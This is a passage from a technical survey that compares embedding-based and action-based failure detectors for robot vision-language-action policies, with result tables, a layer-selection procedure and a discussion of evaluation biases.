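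The layer-16 probe's ROC-AUC fell sharply, to 68.9%, when the researchers applied it to the shaking camera without refitting. This is still above chance, so the probe does not respond only to the black rectangle. A third change, in the image's colours, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so the researchers could not use it to test detection.

Mahato and Ren describe their result as retrospective. The fitting and test runs used the same tasks, starting states and random seed, so a test episode could closely resemble a fitting episode. The probe also learned to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, but the test counted only the last 15. Mahato and Ren conclude that the activations separate these steps in the recorded data, which does not show that the probe could predict failures in independent episodes.

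The failure times are another weakness. They came from unchecked rules that detected a wrong object, a drop or a lack of progress. If no rule applied, the failure time was the end of the episode. In those episodes, the steps to recognise were the last ones, so a step counter would rank them perfectly. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may depend on progress through the task or on poor image quality.

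The study also doesn't show that layer 16 is the best choice. It covers only three of 32 layers, and the program recorded one layer at a time, so each layer's results come from separate runs. Differences between those runs may explain why layer 10 did much worse than the layers tested on either side of it. The 32-layer comparison found no similar drop, but it used different activations, labels and detectors.

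### Layers chosen without a comparison

Other well-known probes were built without comparing layers. *SAFE* uses only the last layer and leaves combining several layers to future work. Rajaprakash and colleagues use the hidden state just before the final layer for both OpenVLA and the flow-based $\pi_0$. Their experiments vary the training and calibration data but not the layer.

VLA-TuG uses layer 18 of $\pi_{0.5}$ and layer 16 of GR00T. Podolinsky and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not analyze the choice of layer systematically, and they plan to add other backbones and action-head layers to their dataset. In $\pi_{0.5}$, layer 18 is the last of the language model's 18 layers. The action expert uses keys and values computed from each layer's input, so it never receives the output of layer 18. This output still contains most of what the earlier layers computed.

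The results for the two policies show what a layer chosen without a search can achieve, but not which layer is better, because the policies and their failures also differ. The next table shows averages over 14 runs of VLA-TuG with GR00T on LIBERO-X, using the constant conformal threshold. TPR counts only alarms raised at or before the onset of failure, while FPR counts any alarm during a successful episode.

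| False-alarm target | Seen tasks: TPR / FPR | Unseen tasks: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% / 9% | 35% / 16% |
| 20% | 73% / 19% | 62% / 37% |
| 30% | 83% / 29% | 77% / 57% |

At a target false-alarm rate of 20%, false alarms rose from 19% of successes on seen tasks to 37% on unseen ones, while the detection rate dropped only modestly. Comparisons between layers should therefore give both rates, since a layer may keep its detection rate on new tasks only by flagging many more successes.

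### Attention, movement direction and gripper state

A detector can extract a few quantities that people can interpret instead of using a whole activation vector. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at ICML 2026, Yang and Mokalla did this with the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO. They summarised how the model distributes its attention over the image. They also trained probes to read movement direction and gripper state from its activations, and used summaries of the probes' outputs to predict failure.

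The movement-direction probe's confidence was the strongest predictor of failure. The attention summaries also predicted failure, and the gripper probes were weaker. The researchers trained control probes on random labels and found that meaningful direction labels were important for the signal, which suggests that it does not come merely from fitting a classifier to the activations. One possible explanation is that the policy's activations represent a less definite movement when it is about to fail.

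These features summarise whole episodes, so the result doesn't show how early a detector could raise an alarm during an episode. They also come from a single policy, so the ranking might differ for a VLA with another kind of action head.

The weak result for gripper state contrasts with FAIL-Detect, whose learned scores sometimes relied on gripper state more than on the images. The two findings are compatible, because FAIL-Detect gave the robot's state directly to one-class scores and used a separate policy for each task. Gripper state is also a legitimate sign of some failures, since a gripper that closes completely has probably missed the object. But gripper state cannot show that the robot has firmly grasped the wrong object.

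An engineer can measure this dependence by swapping the robot-state part of the embedding between rollouts at similar stages of the task, leaving the image part unchanged. If the TPR and FPR drop sharply after this swap but hardly change when only the image parts are swapped, the score mostly tracks the gripper. A few lines of code that check the gripper's width might then work just as well.

### Policy encoders and external encoders

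An external encoder such as DINOv2 or CLIP is trained on a large and varied collection of images rather than one robot's demonstrations, so it may preserve details that a policy's encoder can discard without increasing the action loss. It also works with policies whose activations are inaccessible, and the engineer doesn't have to refit the detector's features whenever the policy changes. However, if the policy misinterprets a scene or an instruction, the external encoder's embeddings can't show the error until the robot's behaviour changes the image.

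There is little direct evidence on whether external encoders or the policy's own embeddings are better for failure detection. FIDeL and Foresight use external encoders, but each also has its own failure score, so their results do not isolate the effect of the encoder. FoMo-FD uses the same encoder for its detector and its policy, so it does not compare the two options either.

Römer and colleagues found that RND works better on the policy's embeddings than on raw images. This supports using some encoder, but it does not show which encoder to use. The choice could matter a great deal, as it did in Cook and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.

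A fair test would compute both embeddings from the same recorded images and use the same failure score, calibration successes and false-alarm target. It would also have to account for the embeddings' different lengths. A Mahalanobis distance on 6,144 numbers needs far more data to estimate its covariance matrix than one on 512, so the shorter embedding could perform better for that reason alone. Reducing both to the same length with PCA removes this advantage but may discard low-variance directions that reveal failures. Running the comparison with and without PCA would show whether the conclusion depends on it.

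The test should include wrong-object failures as well as drops and missed grasps. An external encoder might detect a dropped object as well as the policy's own encoder does, because the drop is visible to both, but do much worse at detecting a misread instruction.

### Choosing on held-out tasks

Trying many layers makes the best one look better than it is. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured accuracy had an independent standard error of three points, the highest would exceed the true value by about six points on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. *SAFE* tunes its settings on the same seen-task rollouts that it uses to report seen-task results and calibrate its thresholds. It does not use the unseen tasks for tuning, so the results on those tasks are the fairer estimate.

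Tuning on seen tasks can also lead to the wrong choice if the robot will face new ones. When Podolinsky and colleagues held out a whole skill, the two-set Mahalanobis score did slightly better than VLA-TuG on seen tasks but much worse on tasks with the new skill. The same could happen with layers, since some may encode which task the robot is doing more strongly than others. The tuning set therefore needs its own held-out tasks, separate from the final test tasks.

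For a robot with 13 tasks, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Set three tasks aside for the final test. Keep all rollouts from the same starting state on one side of each split, to avoid the near-copies in the OpenVLA early-warning study.
2. Write down a short list of candidates before seeing any results. Five sources would be reasonable: the image encoder, a middle backbone layer, the last backbone layer, the average over backbone layers, and the action head. With three ways of pooling each, this gives 15 combinations.
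3. Record all the candidate embeddings during the same rollouts. For OpenVLA, one vector of 4,096 numbers from each of 32 layers takes about 260 kilobytes per step at two bytes per number, or 39 gigabytes for 500 rollouts of 300 steps.
4. Divide the other ten tasks into five pairs. For each pair, fit the score on the remaining eight tasks, set the threshold on separate successes from those eight, and measure TPR and FPR on the pair.
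5. Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed failures and false alarms. If several are within about one standard error of the best, take the simplest.
6. Refit the chosen score on all ten tasks, set its threshold on successful rollouts that played no part in fitting or selection, and run the final test once.

The fourth step takes 75 fits. If each fit takes seven seconds, as training VLA-TuG does, the total is about nine minutes of computing. Collecting the rollouts takes far longer. The same steps can be used for one-class scores, with failed rollouts used only to measure the TPR.

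In the fifth step, the right balance between TPR and FPR depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose one layer gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30%, and another gives 65% and 10%. Their balanced accuracies are close, at 75% and 77.5%. If 100 of 2,000 rollouts fail, the first layer detects 80 failures with 570 false alarms, and the second detects 65 with 190. Detecting the extra 15 failures therefore means 380 more unnecessary interruptions. That may be worthwhile near people but not in a warehouse where a failure means a dropped box.

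The final report should give TPR and FPR for each test task as well as the average, because with only three tasks, one can dominate the average. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole rollouts, not single steps. If disappointing results lead the engineer to try another layer, the three test tasks have become part of the tuning data, and the next test needs new tasks.

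## Embedding scores against action-based scores

Action-based scores use the movements a policy plans instead of its embeddings. Most need no access to the policy's activations, and several need no fitting. In a diffusion policy, the planned chunk of actions depends on the scene only through the embedding, so an ideal score on the sequence of embeddings could match any score on the distribution of planned actions. In practice, engineers fit scores on a few hundred rollouts, and with so little data a pattern can be easier to find in three gripper coordinates than in thousands of activations. Experiments have to settle which kind of score works better, and their results so far conflict.

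### What the action-based scores measure

- Token uncertainty is how improbable the policy considered its own action tokens, for example the largest $-\log p_i$ over the tokens $i$ of one action. It exists only for policies that output tokens.
- Action variance is the spread of several chunks sampled for the same observation, summed over all coordinates.
- Cluster entropy sorts the sampled chunks into groups of similar plans and computes the entropy of the group sizes.
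- Action-chunk entropy (ACE) is the entropy of the sampled gripper positions, added up over the chunk's time steps.
- STAC, the score by Agia and colleagues, is the distance between the distributions of two successive chunks over the time steps they share.
- STAC-Single compares one chunk with the next, as the consistency check in *VLA-FAIL* does, and needs no extra samples.

The variance and the two entropies measure indecision at one moment, while STAC measures a change of plan. A common choice of distance for STAC is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

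$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2}$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are samples from the old plan, and $y$ and $y'$ are samples from the new one. Suppose half of the old samples pass an obstacle on the left, at $-1$, and half on the right, at $+1$. By the next call the robot has committed to the left, so all the new samples are at $-1$. The squared MMD is 0.43, about the same as if all the old samples had been at one position and all the new ones were 0.7 to the side of it. STAC rises even though the robot has done nothing wrong. The entropy of the plans at that time step falls from 0.69 to 0.

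Römer and colleagues observed this weakness of STAC when a policy chooses between several good options. STAC-Single should be less affected, because a robot that has already planned to go left, for example, will usually plan to go left again.

### Policies that perform one task

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores on four simulated tasks, including putting a square on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. They tested each task with the normal camera position and with the camera raised partway through, over 2,000 rollouts in all settings where simulation took little compute. They measured two kinds of accuracy in each of the eight settings, which gives 16 comparisons.

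| Score | Uses | In the top three | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | Embedding | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 |
| RND | Embedding and planned actions | 10 of 16 | 2 |
| STAC | 256 sampled chunks | 9 of 16 | 4 |
| PCA-kmeans | Embedding | 3 of 16 | 0 |

The figure caption and the main text differ on whether logpZO came first nine or ten times. If nine scores were ranked at random, each would reach the top three about five times, so STAC was clearly useful and PCA-kmeans was not. The gap between logpZO and STAC is small, especially since both kinds of accuracy are calculated from the same TPR and TNR and so are not independent.

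The two methods differ more clearly in speed. On the peg task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step and STAC took 1.45 seconds. STAC's alarms also came after the average successful rollout had ended, when a simple timer could have given much the same warning. STAC was too slow for the real robots, so the hardware tests do not include it. In those tests, logpZO ranked in the top three in 9 of 12 accuracy comparisons and first in 7.

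In tests of FIPER, the predictor that requires both an embedding alarm and an action alarm, action-based scores instead did better than embedding scores. This table gives balanced accuracy on the five tasks.

| Task | PCA-kmeans | logpZO | RND-OE | STAC | ACE | FIPER (RND-OE and ACE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 56% | 67% | 59% | 48% | 65% | 66% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 75% | 69% | 70% | 66% | 73% | 73% |
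| Pushing a T-shape (simulated) | 58% | 55% | 55% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 65% | 65% | 72% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 50% | 92% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 96% |
| Average | 61% | 69% | 67% | 68% | 74% | 78% |

The best embedding score beat the best action-based score on three of the five tasks, though it was not the same embedding score each time. ACE has the highest average of the single scores because it did well on every task. Its lowest accuracy was 65%, while logpZO ranged from 55% to 92%. STAC did no better than guessing on sorting, a task that a robot can do in several equally good ways. Römer and colleagues chose the window and threshold type for each score based on performance on these same five tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat too high.

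### Large policies and unseen tasks

The simulated tests in *SAFE* include the widest range of action-based scores. The next table gives the ROC-AUC on tasks not used to fit the scores. Variance, cluster entropy and STAC use ten sampled chunks per step. STAC cannot be computed for OpenVLA, so the last column averages only the other three settings to keep the comparison fair.

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, LIBERO | $\pi_0$ copy, SimplerEnv | Average of four | Average without OpenVLA |
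|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP (probe) | 73.5% | 80.4% | 73.3% | 84.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| SAFE-LSTM (probe) | 72.5% | 84.5% | 71.1% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| Cosine neighbours | 69.5% | 84.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| logpZO | 52.9% | 83.1% | 73.2% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Action variance | 65.4% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
| Cluster entropy | 51.4% | 80.5% | 72.1% | 73.7% | 69.4% | 75.4% |
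| STAC | – | 85.3% | 47.9% | 62.2% | – | 65.1% |
| STAC-Single | – | 81.2% | 69.4% | 70.4% | – | 73.7% |

The probes had the highest averages, but action-based scores came first in two of the four settings: STAC with $\pi_0$-FAST, and the variance of just the gripper command with $\pi_0$. When OpenVLA is excluded, cluster entropy and the cosine distance have equal averages. Token uncertainty was weak, and its best version averaged 62% over the two policies that output tokens.

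On the real Franka arm, SAFE-MLP had a ROC-AUC of 86.8% on seen tasks and 64.2% on unseen ones. STAC-Single scored 45% and 38%, both below chance, so successful rollouts tended to have larger disagreements between plans. One possible reason is that some failing robots froze, and a frozen robot may keep producing the same plan. Reversing the sign of STAC-Single would give 62% on unseen tasks, close to SAFE-MLP, but an engineer would have to know beforehand to reverse it.

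*VLA-FAIL* compared scores that use no failed rollouts. Its embedding score is the Mahalanobis distance on the action expert's last layer. The researchers drew 32 samples per step for STAC, ACE and the diffusion loss, which is the policy's training loss on the chunk it has just planned. Those three were too slow to run live, so they were computed on recorded rollouts. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over six real tasks or four LIBERO-Plus suites. This area depends on how often the policy fails, so only figures within a column are comparable.

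| Score | Real tasks, X-VLA | Real tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | LIBERO-Plus, $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Consistency of single chunks | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Distance and consistency together | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| ACE | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

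Here the consistency check, which takes little compute, beats the Mahalanobis distance in every column. The choice of distance probably does not explain the embedding score's weaker results, since neither RND nor logpZO did better on the same features, on average, in a measure that combines precision with alarm time.

STAC had the oddest results. With X-VLA, it was nearly perfect in simulation but the worst score on the real robot, and with $\pi_{0.5}$ the pattern reversed. STAC could have ranked first or last in a test with only one policy or only one environment.

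### Alarms before the mistake

Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms raised at or before the failure onset. The table shows their early-detection measure, on which random scores would average at most 20%. They group the detector FailureSpot with the action-consistency scores. ActProbe is a small network that uses action chunks. They use the two-set version of the Mahalanobis distance.

| Score | LIBERO-10, $\pi_{0.5}$: seen / unseen | LIBERO-10, GR00T: seen / unseen | LIBERO-X, new skills: seen / unseen |
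|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG (probe) | 75.1% / 47.9% | 70.5% / 47.4% | 67.8% / 39.0% |
| SAFE-LSTM (probe) | 75.5% / 34.9% | 74.1% / 51.2% | 62.5% / 30.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 85.7% / 40.2% | 70.7% / 29.2% | 71.2% / 15.9% |
| FailureSpot | 61.9% / 36.2% | 36.9% / 44.7% | 30.4% / 19.6% |
| STAC | 33.8% / 36.4% | 24.2% / 17.5% | 24.6% / 21.5% |
| ActProbe | 39.3% / 26.7% | 32.4% / 30.1% | 20.3% / 13.6% |

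The embedding scores have a large lead over the action-based scores on seen tasks, but much of it disappears on unseen tasks. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the Mahalanobis score falls from 85.7% to 40.2%, while STAC, which needs no fitting, stays at about 35%. On new skills, the Mahalanobis score does worse than STAC, though neither is useful there. The probes keep more of their advantage.

The action-based scores are close to chance on LIBERO-X, even for seen tasks. This may be because GR00T's most common mistake there was acting on the wrong object. A robot can reach for the wrong mug with a smooth and consistent plan, so its movements may look normal until the mistake.

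### ActProbe: a detector based on action chunks

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that action chunks are enough for early detection. It raises two objections to internal features. First, the engineer needs access to the policy's activations, which closed models do not provide. Second, the activations mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a small probe may learn the training scenes and fail on new tasks.

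ActProbe computes two numbers from each new chunk $a_t$. The first is the average squared difference between the old and new plans over their shared time steps:

$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{(H-s)\,D}\sum_{i=0}^{H-s-1}\lVert a_{t+i|t-s} - a_{t+i|t}\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the chunk length, $s$ is the number of actions the robot executes before replanning, $D$ is the number of values per action, and $a_{j|t}$ is the action that the policy plans at time $t$ for time $j$. The second number is the chunk's size, $\text{ACM}_t = \lVert a_t\rVert$, which should be large when the robot makes violent corrections. OpenVLA has no overlapping plans, so its first number is instead the squared change from one action to the next.

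An LSTM with 32 units takes as input the two numbers and the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed. An embedding of the written instruction, from a separate language model, sets the LSTM's initial state. The network has about 24,000 weights. Its training data includes failed rollouts and has the same whole-rollout labels as SAFE.

Huang and colleagues computed ROC-AUC from the highest score in the first quarter of each rollout. The next table shows averages over the four combinations of policy and benchmark that have both seen and unseen tasks.

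| Score | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 76% | 74% |
| SAFE-MLP | 77% | 65% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 75% | 62% |
| STAC-Single (three combinations, without OpenVLA) | 67% | 68% |
| logpZO, fitted to actions | 68% | 61% |
| Cosine distance between embeddings | 66% | 53% |

SAFE-MLP loses 12 points on unseen tasks while ActProbe loses two, which supports the objection about overfitting. ActProbe can also work across policies, which a probe on one policy's activations generally cannot. After training on GR00T's rollouts, it had a ROC-AUC of 58 to 70% on $\pi_{0.5}$'s rollouts, depending on the type of task.

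However, much of ActProbe's advantage comes from the instruction rather than the actions. In a test on five categories of household task with GR00T, its ROC-AUC averaged 77% with the correct instruction and 67% with none, compared with 66% for SAFE-MLP. On tasks with a coffee machine, removing the instruction lowered ActProbe's ROC-AUC from 82% to 63%. The instruction may help the network distinguish which movements are normal for a task, as intended, but it may also indicate which tasks usually fail.

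The test on a real humanoid robot is weak evidence. Of 24 recorded trials, ActProbe classified 11 correctly, SAFE-MLP 5 and STAC-Single 1. All three did worse than the better of two constant strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, which must be right at least 12 times. The detectors used thresholds taken from simulation, which evidently did not suit the real robot.

ActProbe does well in its own paper but poorly in the VLA-TuG comparison, and the difference is hard to explain completely. Huang and colleagues had up to 50 rollouts per task, while LIBERO-X has ten. Testing a detector on the first quarter of a rollout is also different from testing it on the time before the mistake, because a detector can score well in the first quarter by recognising tasks that usually fail.

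### The best action signal depends on the policy

Action-based scores also differ greatly from one another. In *How VLAs Fail Differently*, Gupta (2026) tested seven simple measures of movement on three policies in simulation. Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT, which picks movements from a learned list, pushed a T-shaped block. ACT, which outputs whole action chunks, passed a cube between two arms. The title is somewhat misleading, because these are small policies for single tasks, and Gupta leaves tests of OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ to future work.

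The ROC-AUCs come from 100 episodes each for Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT and 50 for ACT.

| Measure over the whole episode | Diffusion Policy | VQ-BeT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the movement reverses direction | 79% | 93% | 91% |
| Jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) | 41% | 88% | 69% |
| Agreement in direction between successive changes | 70% | 86% | 71% |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 41% | 69% | 52% |
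| Time spent nearly still | 50% | 49% | 53% |

Reversals predicted failure for all three policies. Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT, probably because switching between entries in its list makes the arm jump, while the diffusion process smooths the arm's movements whether or not they are right. Gupta emphasises that speed checks, a common safety measure in robot software, were of little use for predicting failure. A speed limit can still prevent damage, but it is a poor way to judge whether the task is going well.

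VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy are more directly comparable because both did the same task from the same starting states. ACT's intermediate result for jerk could come from its different task and robot. Diffusion Policy had only 117 stalled steps in 200 episodes, and stalling did not predict failure, although Gupta describes the policy's failures as smooth but stalled.

These measures summarise finished episodes, so the high figures for reversals do not show that a detector could raise an alarm in time. The study includes no embedding scores. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that an action-based score chosen on one policy can do no better than chance on another.

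### Rollout length

Failed rollouts often run longer than successful ones, which favours step counters and running totals. Even a score that does not accumulate benefits from the extra time. Suppose a score is independent random noise at each step, a success lasts $n_s$ steps and a failure lasts $n_f$. The highest value over both rollouts is equally likely to fall on any step, so the ROC-AUC is

$$\frac{n_f}{n_f + n_s}$$

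If a success takes 200 steps and a failure takes 500, this is 71%, about the same as several real scores in the tables above. At a threshold that flags 10% of successes, the noise would flag $1 - 0.9^{2.5} = 23\%$ of failures.

*SAFE* removes this advantage on LIBERO by cutting all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. This makes $n_f$ equal to $n_s$, and the noise score's ROC-AUC returns to 50%.

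Römer and colleagues criticize cumulative scores because they worked much better on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, and because they raised alarms late. This criticism also applies to STAC in its original form.

Huang and colleagues describe no correction for rollout length, and using only the first quarter of each rollout does not remove its effect. If a success lasts 100 steps and a failure 200, their first quarters end at steps 25 and 50, so a step counter would still separate them perfectly. ActProbe receives the elapsed time as an input, and only failures are still running at the late steps of its training rollouts, which could teach the network to raise its score with time. This may partly explain its ROC-AUC of 98 to 99% over whole rollouts with OpenVLA and GR00T. Its early results are far from perfect, so it is not simply a step counter, but comparing it with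 one would show how much elapsed time contributes.

The early-detection measure for VLA-TuG is biased in the other direction. It counts false alarms throughout a successful run but counts correct alarms only until the failure begins. A noisy action-based score therefore has more chances to raise a false alarm than a correct one, which may contribute to the low results for STAC and ActProbe.

### Other reasons the rankings conflict

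Papers often use the same name for different scores. In FAIL-Detect, logpZO uses image features and the robot's state from successful demonstrations. In SAFE, both logpZO and RND use two networks, one for successful embeddings and one for failed ones, and the failure score is the difference between their outputs. Huang and colleagues fit logpZO to actions, so its poor results there don't show how well it works on embeddings. STAC uses 256 samples in one study, 32 in another and 10 in others, and estimates from fewer samples are noisier.

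The distance scores in *SAFE* and those of Podolinsky and colleagues subtract the distance to failed rollouts, while STAC and ACE need no failures, so comparing them measures the value of failure data as well as that of embeddings. The Mahalanobis distance in *VLA-FAIL* uses no failure data, which makes it a fairer test of embeddings against action-based scores. In that test, the consistency check was more accurate than the Mahalanobis distance.

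Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between test splits. In *SAFE*, the Mahalanobis score averaged 53% on unseen SimplerEnv tasks, with a standard deviation of 32 points over three splits. Each robot there had only one unseen task per split, so the result depended heavily on which task it was. SAFE-MLP leads logpZO by ten points in the same setting, but the standard error of that difference would also be about ten points if the two results varied independently. Both methods were tested on the same splits, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but it cannot be calculated from the published averages.

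The choice of score also depends on how the policy fails. Consistency scores suit jerky failures better than smooth ones, while an embedding score may detect a smooth failure if the policy's activations differ from those in normal rollouts. An engineer can watch a few dozen of the policy's failures and count how many involve erratic movement. If most do, comparing successive action chunks is a reasonable first choice because it takes almost no compute. If most look smooth, there is more reason to record embeddings and collect failures for a probe.
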